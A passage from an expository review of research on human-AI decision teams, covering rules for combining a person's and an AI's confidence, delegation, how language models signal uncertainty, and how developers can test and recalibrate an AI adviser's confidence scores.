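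The comparison with the multicalibrated AI is cleaner because only the AI's numbers changed. Multicalibration raised the share of best guesses by only about two percentage points. The evidence for that gain was strong when people's first guess had been right (odds of more than 100 to 1) and weak when it had been wrong (about 2.6 to 1). A larger reduction in misalignment might have helped more, but the experiment doesn't show this.

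The theory also explains less of the result than one might expect. The researchers calculated the best accuracy an ideal monotone player could have reached in each group, and it was almost the same across groups, while people's actual accuracy differed more. Alignment may therefore help more by making a good rule easier to find than by raising the best possible accuracy.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues offer some support for this idea in their 2026 work on learning. With perfect alignment, the person needs only one cut-off on the AI's scale for each level of their own confidence. Someone with five levels who works with an AI that has 11 then has five cut-offs to learn instead of the 55 combinations counted earlier. The researchers proved that regret after T decisions is then at most on the order of √(H × T × log T), where H is again the person's number of confidence levels. This bound does not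 depend on the number of levels on the AI's scale.

They tested this by running learning algorithms on the data from the card game and the four earlier tasks. Algorithms that looked for cut-offs lost less than one that treated each combination separately, even though alignment was never perfect. The census task was again the exception, because there the chance of a yes did not rise steadily with the AI's confidence. Since the test used algorithms rather than people, it shows only that alignment makes the problem easier.

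### When a rule combines the two answers

Nalisnick and colleagues studied what happens to the partners' calibration when a rule determines the final decision. They assumed that each partner is calibrated with respect to some grouping of cases, and that the AI outputs probabilities while the person gives only an answer.

Researchers have proved that even the best possible rule for combining a person's answer with an AI's probabilities generally loses the person's calibration, while keeping the AI's. A doctor who is 60% sure of a diagnosis and one who is 95% sure may both just answer "yes", so the rule gives both cases the same probability. In a simulation in which each partner sorted cases into four groups, the combined prediction had an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero over the AI's groups. Over the person's groups, the ECE was 0.09 when the partners had overlapping information and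 0.14 when their information was unrelated. The combined prediction may still be more accurate than either partner's, but it leaves out some of what the person knew.

A more serious problem arises when the rule counts the same evidence twice. A method that Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers published in 2021 treats the person's answer as new evidence and updates the AI's probability by Bayes' rule. Suppose the AI gives a 70% chance of yes, and the person, who answers correctly 80% of the time whether the truth is yes or no, also answers yes. The combined probability is

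(0.8 × 0.7) / (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.90

This is correct if, among cases with the same true answer, the person's errors are unrelated to the AI's. But if both judged the same photograph and the AI's 70% already accounts for everything in it, the person's answer adds no information and the probability should stay at 70%.

Improving the AI's calibration doesn't fix this and can make the combination worse. Nalisnick and colleagues adjusted an image classifier's confidence without changing its answers, then combined each version with answers people had given for the same distorted images. The best-calibrated version never produced the best combination, presumably because some miscalibrated versions partly offset the double counting.

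The researchers found the same contrast with pictures of skin lesions, using other models in place of people. When the simulated person was given only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location on the body, the best-calibrated classifier gave the best combination. When the simulated person was also given the picture, that classifier generally didn't. This held in 55 of 56 comparisons after the researchers added random errors or a systematic bias to the simulated person's answers. The size of the effect with real doctors is unknown.

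### When a rule chooses who decides

Delegation doesn't change either partner's calibration, because the final answer comes unchanged from one of them. The component that chooses between them needs to be well calibrated. It should send a case to the person when the person is more likely than the AI to be right, so it has to estimate the person's chance of being right before they have looked at the case.

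Suppose an AI is right on 75% of scans of every kind, while a radiologist is right on 90% of one kind and 50% of another, and the two kinds are equally common. If whoever assigns the scans can't tell the kinds apart, they will estimate the radiologist's accuracy at 70% and send every scan to the AI, so the team is right 75% of the time. The 70% estimate is calibrated, but it is too coarse to show which scans the radiologist reads better than the AI. If they can tell the kinds apart, they will send the first kind to the radiologist and the second to the AI, and the team is right 82.5% of the time.

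Nalisnick and colleagues proved that this is the general requirement. The chooser makes the best possible decisions only if its groups never mix cases on which the person is better with cases on which the AI is better. As people become more expert, they tend to make finer distinctions, and their advantage over the AI may come and go between cases that look alike to the chooser. It then needs finer groups to keep up. At the extreme, it would have to know so much about the person's judgement that it could replace them. (Higher accuracy alone doesn't create this difficulty. Someone who beats the AI on every kind of case is easy to delegate to.)

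Training cannot remove the limit that hidden information places on delegation. If a radiologist does well on some scans because they have spoken to the patient, a system that uses only the scan to choose between the radiologist and the AI has to rely on the radiologist's average accuracy across patients with similar scans. Nalisnick and colleagues therefore prefer combining the person's and the AI's answers to delegating when the person has a lot of private information, because the person's answer then brings some of that information into the decision.

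### Which disagreements a team has to win

Campagner and colleagues start from the outcomes instead of the confidence scores. They record whether the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the final decision were each right. If the team always keeps an answer on which both partners agree, they proved that it beats both partners exactly when two conditions hold:

- Human correction: when the final decision sides with the person against the AI, the person is right more often than not.
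- Algorithmic correction: when the final decision sides with the AI against the person, the AI is right more often than not.

On the boxes, MCS fails both conditions, since it sides with the wrong partner in all six disagreements.

The researchers also derived a general version, because teams sometimes reject an answer that both partners gave. R is the share of cases in which the team rejects a shared right answer, minus the share in which it rejects a shared wrong one. The team beats both partners if and only if each kind of correction, measured as right decisions minus wrong ones, exceeds R. This condition can be used afterwards to find where a team went wrong, though it is more a way of counting outcomes than a theory of teamwork.

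Campagner and colleagues applied the conditions to seven clinical data sets in which doctors made a diagnosis, saw an AI's diagnosis, and then made a final decision. Five of the AIs were simulated, and the ones in the spinal X-ray and colorectal studies were real.

| Study | Doctors alone | AI alone | Team | Sided with doctor: right / wrong | Sided with AI: right / wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
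| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 / 238 | 46 / 21 |
| Electrocardiograms | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 / 102 | 71 / 12 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 / 649 | 376 / 75 |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 / 350 | 184 / 61 |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 / 345 | 174 / 141 |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 / 251 | 827 / 540 |
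| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 / 9 | 38 / 5 |

The team did better than the doctors alone in all seven studies, but better than the AI alone in only three. In those three, the doctors were at least as accurate as the AI, which matches the pattern in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. In the other four, the doctors' corrections did not improve on the AI's performance. The large gain on spinal X-rays comes from only seven orthopaedists.

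Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI makes people less willing to correct it. But their counts point to disuse, the rejection of correct advice, as the main problem. In the four studies that fell short, doctors whose first answer was right kept it against a mistaken AI in about 85% to 91% of cases, so they were quite willing to overrule the AI. Doctors whose first answer was wrong also kept it, against an AI that was right, in 59% to 84% of cases. The test for human correction is also harder to pass with a more accurate AI, because the AI is right in more of the disagreements.

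### What else a team needs to know

Peng and colleagues find that successful methods of combining predictions rely on one of two kinds of extra information: knowing that the partners' errors are independent, or having data on how the partners behave together.

Independence makes MCS a good rule. Suppose that yes and no are equally common, both partners are calibrated, and their errors are unrelated once the truth is fixed. The evidence from the two partners then multiplies:

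odds of yes = person's odds × AI's odds

If the person reports 0.4 and the AI reports 0.9, the combined odds of yes are 0.67 × 9 = 6, or an 86% chance. The more confident partner always determines the answer in this calculation, so MCS gives the best possible answer and can't do worse than either partner. This helps explain why MCS worked in the robot experiment when the AI's confidence was informative, since nothing that misled an operator on a given trial could also mislead the AI.

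But it isn't enough for the partners to make different errors. When a box is wrongly labelled, exactly one partner is mistaken every time, so the two never share that error, and MCS still fails. Independence is also hard to achieve in practice, because people and AIs usually look at much the same evidence.

A team can make up for this if it has records of both partners' answers and confidence on the same cases, along with the correct answers. For the boxes, these records would show that the answer is yes when the two probabilities match and no when they differ, a rule that is right for all 35. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the rule comes from data about these two partners and nobody claims it would work for others.

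The records have to include the answers people gave before they saw the AI's advice, and enough cases to cover rare combinations of answers and confidence. Both partners report 0.4 on only two boxes in 35, so collecting 20 examples of that combination would take about 350 boxes. If the AI turns out to be the more accurate partner at every combination, the team can't gain anything by choosing between the two.

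## How well do language models signal their errors to the people they advise?

Any rule for weighing an AI's answer against a person's answer requires some indication of how likely the AI is to be right. Language models usually give advice in prose, and in tests, readers could barely tell from the prose which answers were wrong. The models' internal probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones better, but readers rarely see these probabilities. Models can also state their confidence as a percentage, but it tends to be too high on hard questions.

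### Where the confidence comes from

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes three common ways to estimate a language model's confidence. The first uses the probabilities that the model gives to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) as it writes. On a multiple-choice question, the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D estimate its confidence in each option. The second is to ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree, so 14 matching answers out of 20 would mean 70% confidence. The third is to ask the model how sure it is.

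These methods can disagree because they measure different things. A token probability measures how likely the model is to write a particular word next, not how likely a claim is to be true. A model that has just written an argument for C will almost certainly choose C, however weak the argument was. Comparing repeated answers can reveal uncertainty but not a consistent mistake, since a model can give the same wrong answer 20 times out of 20. A stated percentage is also generated text, and it follows human habits of expressing confidence.

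Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that ordinary chat models stated their confidence as a multiple of five 91% of the time, and reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did so 61% of the time. Fewer than 1% of token probabilities were multiples of five. For GPT-4o and two Llama models, token probabilities tended to be higher than stated confidence, and stated confidence was often slightly better calibrated. But the models had reasoned in writing first, which inflates token probabilities, so this wasn't a fair test of the two methods.

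### What readers infer from the prose

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024, later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues compared models' internal confidence with the confidence people inferred from the models' explanations. In the first experiment, 122 people each read a model's answers and explanations for 40 questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right, without seeing the model's internal confidence.

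For multiple-choice questions, the researchers took the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the four answer letters. For short trivia answers, they asked the model whether its own answer was true or false and used the probability it gave to "true".

| Model and questions | Model's accuracy | AUROC2 of internal confidence | AUROC2 of readers' estimates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
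| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 55% | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 50% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 63% | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' explanations left out most of the information in their probabilities. Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy. For GPT-3.5, the expected calibration error (ECE) of readers' estimates was about 0.29, whether or not they thought they knew the subject.

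Some of this overestimation may come from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions that covered the whole range of the model's internal confidence, so people saw more low-confidence answers than they would in normal use. This doesn't explain why people were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, since that should be easier when the model's confidence varies widely.

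In a second experiment, with 179 other people, the models wrote explanations at three lengths, using the words "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". People trusted the answers more when the wording was more confident and when the explanation was longer. The extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUROC2 was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure".

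The researchers had assigned the wording without regard to the model's internal confidence. To estimate the effect of wording that reflects that confidence, they kept only the cases where the two happened to match, such as "not sure" on an answer with low internal confidence. In those cases, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But nobody in the experiment used a model whose wording always matched its confidence, and people who did might learn to rely on the wording more.

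Matching the wording improved readers' trust in the answers but not their own accuracy. On the multiple-choice questions, people also gave their own final answers, which were about as accurate as the model's (51% against 52% with GPT-3.5, and 45% against 47% with PaLM 2). When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Like the people in Zhang and colleagues' income experiment, they could tell that an answer was doubtful but had no better one to give.

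Steyvers and colleagues offer two possible reasons why a model's explanations sound more confident than its probabilities. Developers train models on people's preferences between replies, and people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations. A model may also write whatever best fits the answer it has already given, so the explanation reads like an argument for that answer. The experiments didn't test either idea.

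### Guessing instead of declining

GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 are very old, but newer models still give wrong answers when they could say that they don't know. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" covers only the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, and is the share of those on which it gives a wrong answer instead of declining. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both released in November 2026 and tested at maximum effort.

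The hallucination rate does not determine a model's ECE or AUROC2. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 59%, which means it gets about 24 of the other 40 wrong and declines about 16. Then 60 of its 84 answers, or 71%, are right. If it gives every answer 71% confidence, its ECE is 0 and its AUROC2 is 0.5. If it gives its right answers 99% confidence and its wrong ones 1%, its hallucination rate is the same, but its ECE is 0.01 and its AUROC2 is 1.

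A low rate doesn't make a model a good adviser either. The lowest in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* is 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that evidently declines almost every question it can't answer. Of the measures used so far, this rate is closest to the false-alarm rate behind AUROC2, with answering treated as "high confidence" and declining as "low confidence". Calculating the hit rate as well would require knowing how many of the declined questions the model would have got right.

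Rates from different months may not be comparable, because in October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) removed the questions that had become too easy, added new ones and corrected others.

The firm also has a ranking that rewards calibration. It is mainly for "decision models", which choose from a fixed list of options and give each one a probability. If p is the probability of the chosen answer, and c is 1 when that answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, Artificial Analysis scores each question as

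50 × (1 + c − (p − c)²)

A right answer at 90% confidence earns 99.5 points, while a wrong answer earns 9.5 at 90% confidence and 37.5 at 50%. The score combines accuracy with the quality of the confidence, so a high total doesn't show which of the two a model is good at.

### How well calibrated are stated percentages?

Michael and colleagues measured the calibration of 11 models on six sets of questions. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, while their accuracy averaged 79%. They were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect.

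One set of questions let the researchers vary the difficulty precisely. The model guessed how long a person of a given sex and minimum age would live, then stated the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers calculated the real chance from American life tables. On average, the models stated a 34% chance of being within one year, when the real chance was 10%. For being within 20 years, they stated 81%, when the real chance was 92%.

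On this task, the five reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the six chat models. The reasoning models' stated confidence also followed their real chance of success much more closely, with an average correlation of 0.94 against 0.48. But the difficulty of this task is obvious from the question, since 20 years is clearly easier than one, and real questions seldom make their difficulty so clear.

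In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found far larger calibration errors on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test of expert knowledge. The ten models they tested had ECEs from 0.47 to 0.85. Both studies tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had an ECE of 0.10 on lifespans and 0.73 on the exam. A model's ECE on one kind of question is therefore a poor guide to its calibration on another.

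A model with a very high ECE can still give useful signals about which of its answers are more likely to be wrong. Gemini 3 Flash stated 89% confidence on average and had an ECE of 0.50, which puts its accuracy at about 39% if it was overconfident throughout. Wang and colleagues also discarded its answers step by step, starting with the least confident, and measured the accuracy of those that remained. Averaged over all the steps, this accuracy was 53%. If Gemini's confidence had been uninformative, the average would have equalled its overall accuracy, so its less confident answers were probably wrong more often.

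That average depends on accuracy as well as on the ranking of answers, so it can't replace AUROC2. In Xu and colleagues' tests, GPT-5-mini's AUROC2 ranged from chance to about 0.8, depending on the questions. All the models in these calibration studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for GPT-6.2 or its rivals.

### Do models act on the confidence they state?

Wang and colleagues also tested whether models decline to answer when their stated confidence is too low for the stakes. They told each model that a right answer earned one point, a wrong one cost λ points, and declining earned nothing. With confidence c, the expected score from answering is

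c − (1 − c) × λ

which is positive only when c is above λ / (1 + λ). A model should therefore answer only above 91% confidence when the penalty is 10, and only above 99% when it is 100.

The models almost never declined to answer, even at the highest penalties for wrong answers. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference. Their stated confidence didn't change with the penalty either, which is appropriate because the penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right.

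The researchers then applied the rule themselves, using each model's stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, every model's score improved. Gemini 3 Flash went from −0.52 to −0.17 on the study's adjusted scale, and GPT-5 nano from −0.69 to just below zero. Yet all ten models still scored below zero, the score for declining every question. Using their stated confidence prevented many heavily penalized mistakes, but the models still gave too many wrong answers with very high confidence.

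The study had no human participants, so it doesn't measure trust or team accuracy. But its results do mean that users can't assume a model was sure just because it answered. They have to ask for its confidence and decide what level is high enough.

### Does more detail make people check more?

A single percentage may hide differences in a model's confidence between parts of its reply. Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether showing uncertainty in more detail helps. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. Participants could follow links in the answer or search the web before deciding.

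One group saw no information about uncertainty. A second saw one stated uncertainty figure for the whole answer, and a third saw the arguments for and against the answer, each with its own figure. The fourth saw individual words shaded by their token probabilities.

| Uncertainty shown for | Agreement with the AI | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 67.4% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
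| The whole answer | 65.7% | 4.09 | 61.7% |
| Each argument | 66.9% | 3.96 | 64.6% |
| Each word | 73.0% | 4.16 | 64.8% |

Shading the words made people agree with the AI more often, apparently both when it was right (89%, against 83% with no uncertainty shown) and when it was wrong (57% against 52%). Disuse therefore fell but misuse rose, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

Showing uncertainty for each argument led people to search the web less often, on 25% of questions compared with 34% in the group that saw no uncertainty. Villavicencio and colleagues warn that this display steers people away from independent checking. But the searches people skipped seem to have been mostly unnecessary, since those who saw the display still searched on 34% of the questions the AI got wrong and only 16% of those it got right.

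They also clicked on fewer links (32% against 56%). The size of this effect is uncertain because the paper elsewhere gives the same group's rate as 12% when the AI was right and 20% when it was wrong, and those rates can't average 32%.

Team accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, so the positive findings concern only reliance and checking. We also can't credit these findings to the level of detail alone, because the displays took their figures from different sources and one presented the arguments as a diagram.

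### Quiz teams with two AI partners

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, measured team accuracy. In two quiz tournaments, 23 experienced players formed nine teams and chose AI partners from a pool of 16. On 1,440 occasions, a team agreed on an answer, saw two AIs' answers, confidence and explanations, and then gave a final answer.

The players' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and an AI picked at random from the team's two was right 59.4% of the time. The final answers were right 81.7% of the time, compared with the 77.6% a team would have scored by always picking the right AI whenever at least one of them was right, so the players contributed more than a choice between the AIs. However, the question writers had looked for questions on which people and AIs have different weaknesses. The best AI in the pool also scored about 80% on the study's questions, so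 a team with that partner had much less room to improve on it.

Stated confidence contributed little to this success and did not strongly predict whether players switched to an AI's answer. One of the researchers watched recordings of the matches and noted the reasons players gave for their decisions. Players cited agreement between the AIs for 55% of decisions, their own knowledge for 35%, and confidence for only 2%. Decisions based on confidence were right 52% of the time, compared with 92% for those based on the players' own knowledge.

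The 52% comes from only a few dozen decisions, and players may have relied on confidence mainly when they had no other basis for choosing. But confidence was also a poor guide because different people had built the AIs, so 90% from one AI didn't mean the same as 90% from another. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. The players correctly answered nitrogen, as did one AI with 87% confidence, but the other AI answered carbon with 93%. Maximum confidence slating (MCS) between the two AIs would have chosen carbon, but the players kept nitrogen.

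Agreement between the AIs seems to have been a much better guide. Gor and colleagues report that decisions based on it were right every time, but this can't cover every case, because teams abandoned a correct first answer more than 10% of the time when both AIs gave the same wrong answer. An AI's agreement with the players could also mislead them. When one AI repeated their wrong answer and the other gave the right one, they failed to switch 64.5% of the time.

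The study didn't randomly vary the confidence scores, so it can't show how the teams would have done with better scores. The players learned which AIs to trust by watching them play. When the two AIs disagreed and one was right, teams picked the right one 27% of the time early in the tournament and 75% by the end.

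## How should an AI adviser's confidence be tested and repaired before it is used?

Developers should first check the AI's confidence scores against known answers, and then test the AI together with the people who will use it. If the scores are too high or too low overall, developers can usually correct them with a few hundred past cases. If the scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones, this correction won't help, and hiding the scores may be better. Teaching people to judge their own accuracy may also help, but it can backfire when the AI's confidence is misleading.

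### What to measure, and in what order

| Test | What it measures | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy of the person and of the AI | Which partner is stronger | Which answers to trust |
| Reliability diagram and expected calibration error (ECE) | Whether scores are too high or too low | Whether scores separate right answers from wrong ones |
| AUROC2 | How well scores separate right answers from wrong ones | Whether people can take the numbers at face value |
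| The same measures on disagreements | Whether the score is a good guide when person and AI differ | What people do with the score |
| Trial with real operators | Accuracy of the team | Rare failures, unless the trial includes them |

Developers can use past cases for everything except the trial, as long as they know the right answers and recorded what people answered before seeing the AI's advice.

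The test cases should resemble the ones people will face. *Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024), for example, reports a series of experiments on the same income-prediction task that Zhang and colleagues used. The AI was well calibrated overall, but each participant would see only 20 of its predictions, so the researchers chose 20 on which it was also calibrated. Its confidence averaged 60% on ten of them, of which it got six right, and 90% on the other ten, of which it got nine right.

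A small test leaves a lot of uncertainty. If an AI is right on a share p of n cases, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

If an AI is right on 70% of 50 cases, its real accuracy could be anywhere from 57% to 83%, a margin of about 13 percentage points either way. Narrowing the margin to five points takes about 320 cases.

Measuring calibration takes more data than measuring accuracy because each level of confidence needs enough cases of its own. Fifty cases split evenly into five groups leave ten per group, and the measured accuracy of a group of ten can easily be off by 25 percentage points. The ECE also counts chance gaps between confidence and accuracy as errors, so it is hard to interpret without knowing the number of cases. If cases were spread evenly over confidence scores from 50% to 90%, a perfectly calibrated AI would have an ECE of about 0.10 on average with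 50 cases and about 0.02 with 1,000.

AUROC2 has the same problem. If an AI gets 35 of 50 cases right and its measured AUROC2 is 0.65, the margin of error is roughly 0.16 either way, so its real AUROC2 could be anywhere from about 0.49 (useless) to 0.81 (very good).

There is also no agreed pass mark. Nguyen and colleagues based the cut-offs for their two AIs, 0.65 and 0.55, on the spread among their own participants, whose AUROC2s ranged from 0.45 to 0.85.

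No single cut-off would suit every team, because the gain also depends on the human partner's accuracy. According to Li and Steyvers' formula, when the partner and the AI are each right 70% of the time and the AI has an AUROC2 of 0.65, the partner gains between four and five points over always following the AI. The 60% accurate partner in the earlier example gains about one point.

Developers should repeat these measures on the cases where the person and the AI disagree, because a good average can hide bad scores there. This shrinks the sample again. If the person and the AI are each right 70% of the time on questions with two possible answers, and their errors are unrelated, 50 cases will contain about 21 disagreements, and the AI's accuracy on those will be uncertain by about 21 percentage points.

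Ma and colleagues suggest looking for the causes of bad decisions by sorting disagreements between the person and the AI by whether each one's confidence "matched" the outcome, meaning that it was high on a right answer or low on a wrong one. If most errors come from cases where only the person's confidence was mismatched, the person's confidence needs work. This is a reasonable way to look for causes, but mismatches don't show that an AI is miscalibrated. In their own 20 cases, the AI's confidence equaled its accuracy at both the high and low levels, yet seven predictions were mismatched because six low-confidence predictions were right and one high-confidence prediction was wrong.

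The last step is a trial with real operators, which should compare the team with the person alone, the AI alone, and the same team using a different confidence score or none. A score can pass every earlier test and still not help. In one of the income experiments, 94 people saw the calibrated AI's predictions either with or without its confidence. Those who saw the confidence followed less of the AI's wrong advice but also less of its right advice, and their accuracy was not significantly different from that of the others.

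Trials need many participants because accuracy varies widely between people. In a later experiment in the same series, the standard deviation of accuracy between participants was 11 points. At that level, a trial needs about 76 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference. Few organisations can spare that many rescue operators, but having each operator work with both versions would reduce the number needed.

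### Why the trial should include bad advice

The strongest case for testing people with poor AI output comes from *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025), a study of 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases and rated how concerned they were about each patient. Good performance meant high concern for patients who were heading for an emergency and low concern for the others.

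Participants worked without AI, with a percentage showing how likely the patient was to need emergency attention, with AI annotations that highlighted relevant data, or with both the percentage and the annotations. When the AI's predictions were most correct, people did 53% to 67% better than without AI. When the predictions were most misleading, people did 96% to 120% worse. (A fall of more than 100% is possible only if the measure can go below zero, presumably because people became more worried about stable patients than about those in danger. These figures aren't changes in the percentage of correct answers.)

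Nurses followed the AI's misleading predictions even on cases they found easy without it, where they should have been able to correct its mistakes. The annotations didn't prevent this, even when the highlighted data contradicted the prediction. In Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), Rayo says the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, "swept everything else away".

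The study varied the quality of the predictions, not the calibration of the AI's confidence. Even a perfectly calibrated AI would estimate a low risk for some patients shortly before an emergency, so the results don't show whether better calibration would have prevented the harm. But they show why a trial shouldn't report only an average. Suppose an AI raises people's accuracy by five points on 90 patients out of 100 but lowers it from 80% to 40% on the other ten. Average accuracy would rise by half a point, so a trial that reported only the average would show a small improvement and hide the large drop on those ten patients.

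Morey and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results separately for cases where the AI does well, struggles and fails. They also found that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicted who would recover from the AI's mistakes, so an organisation can't skip the trial by hiring experienced staff. They admit that such trials are slow and expensive compared with testing the AI alone. (They developed the testing method they recommend, but the argument for separate reporting doesn't depend on their version of it.)

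### Correcting scores that are too high or too low

The simplest repair is temperature scaling, which divides every score's log-odds by the same number T:

logit(new confidence) = logit(old confidence) / T

Scores on a two-way question move towards 50% when T is above 1 and away from it when T is below 1. Suppose an AI is right on 75% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence. A probability of 90% is odds of 9 to 1, and 75% is odds of 3 to 1. Since 3 is the square root of 9, T should be 2.

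| Old confidence | Old odds | New odds (T = 2) | New confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 9 | 3 | 75% |
| 80% | 4 | 2 | 67% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 1.22 | 55% |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 50% |

Developers choose the T that makes the known outcomes of past cases most probable, then check the new scores on cases they didn't use to choose it.

One number can't fix every pattern of errors. If the AI in the example was already right on 60% of its 60% answers, temperature scaling would make those scores too low. Platt scaling has two numbers to adjust:

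logit(new confidence) = a × logit(old confidence) + b

With a = 0.39 and b = 0.25, the formula turns 90% into 75% and leaves 60% unchanged. Vodrahalli and colleagues used the same kind of formula to exaggerate an AI's confidence, but here developers fit it to how often the AI is right instead of to how people react. More flexible curves can fit more irregular patterns, but they need more data and are more likely to fit noise.

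### Correcting scores for sure and unsure people separately

A single correction curve can't fix a confidence score if the AI's accuracy at that score depends on how sure the person is. Suppose an AI reports 70% confidence on 200 cases. It is right on 85 of the 100 cases where the person was unsure of their own answer, and on 55 of the 100 where the person was sure. Overall, it is right on 140 of the 200, or 70%, so the score looks perfectly calibrated and neither scaling method would change it. Correcting each group separately would change the score to 85% when the person is unsure and 55% when the person is sure.

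This is multicalibration, which Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez carried out in their card game by histogram binning. Within each level of human confidence, they sorted the AI's scores into groups of equal size and replaced each score with the frequency observed in its group. They then measured the average and largest remaining reversals. The average is useful because the largest may come from a combination that rarely occurs.

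The correction needs a lot of data. Five levels of human confidence and ten groups of AI scores make 50 combinations, so 100 cases in each would require 5,000 in total. People also have to state their confidence before every piece of advice, which is a burden in a rescue. Since the gain in the card game was small, the correction may not be worth the trouble unless a test on disagreements has found a large problem.

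### Scores that carry no information

Rescaling can't help if an AI's AUROC2 is close to 0.5, so developers need to estimate its confidence differently, which may not require a new model. Li and Steyvers mention ensemble methods, which run several versions of a model and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. If that doesn't help, developers have to change the model or its training and then repeat all the tests, because its accuracy may also change.

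Until an AI's confidence scores improve, it is sensible to hide them and tell people how often the AI is right overall. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* describes scores that were probably not worth showing. People answered logic questions from a law-school admission test with advice from a version of ChatGPT, which often assigned very high probabilities to its wrong answers. People who saw these probabilities answered 47.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only the AI's answer. With 20 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest effect in either direction, but it found no benefit from showing the probabilities.

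People lose nothing if an uninformative confidence percentage is hidden, as long as they can still see the AI's answer. Hiding the answer too would remove any help it would have given.

### How a change of conditions undoes calibration

Calibration belongs to an AI and a set of cases together, so it can disappear when the cases change. Suppose a hospital's AI is calibrated on a unit where half the patients turn out to need emergency care. The hospital then installs it on a ward where only one patient in ten does. If emergencies look the same in both places, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the change in how common emergencies are:

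new odds = 4 × (1/9) / 1 = 0.44

A score that meant an 80% risk on the old unit now means a risk of about 31%. The AI still ranks patients as well as before, and developers can restore its calibration by subtracting 2.2 from every log-odds score, but only after someone notices the change.

Calibration can also depend on the mix of easy and hard cases. The AI described earlier, which reports 70% confidence on every case but is right on 85% of easy cases and 55% of hard ones, is calibrated only when the two kinds are equally common. If a rescue team moves to a building where 80% of cases are hard, the AI's accuracy falls to 61% while its confidence stays at 70%. An AI that reports 85% on easy cases and 55% on hard ones stays calibrated in both buildings, which is another advantage of confidence that varies with the AI's chance of being right.

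A dirty camera or a new type of robot is harder to correct for, because the same evidence may no longer indicate the same thing. The ranking may get worse along with the calibration, and developers need new cases with known answers to work out a correction. If the AI can't detect the change, it might not lower its confidence.

A new version of the AI also needs new tests, since the old T was fitted to the old version's scores. Morey and colleagues warn that fixing one failure can create others, and that no test before deployment can cover everything. They would put more effort into helping people recognise and recover from unexpected failures. That seems right as an addition to testing, but it is hard to do, since participants in their own nursing study couldn't reliably tell when the predictions were wrong.

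### Calibrating the person

A person who misjudges their own accuracy can misuse even a perfect confidence score. In the income experiment with 94 people, those whose self-confidence was worse calibrated made more wrong final decisions, both when the AI's advice was right (a correlation of 0.40) and when it was wrong (0.34). These correlations don't establish cause, and people who are bad at the task may also be bad at judging their own accuracy.

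Ma and colleagues then tried three ways of calibrating people's self-confidence, with 241 people working without AI. One group had to explain why their answer might be wrong before rating their confidence. Another placed small bets on their answers. The third made 20 practice predictions beforehand, learned the right answer after each, and saw a reliability diagram of their own confidence. All three groups were more accurate than people who had no help. Explaining and feedback also improved calibration, but betting didn't. People found explaining the most demanding. The people who had no help were the worst calibrated, but they rated their own confidence as more appropriate than the explaining and feedback groups rated theirs.

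In the final experiment, 57 people went through the feedback session and 60 didn't. All of them then worked with an AI that was right 75% of the time. The group that received feedback was more accurate than the other group, and was the only one to beat the AI. Ma and colleagues see this as a sign that calibrating people can lead to complementarity.

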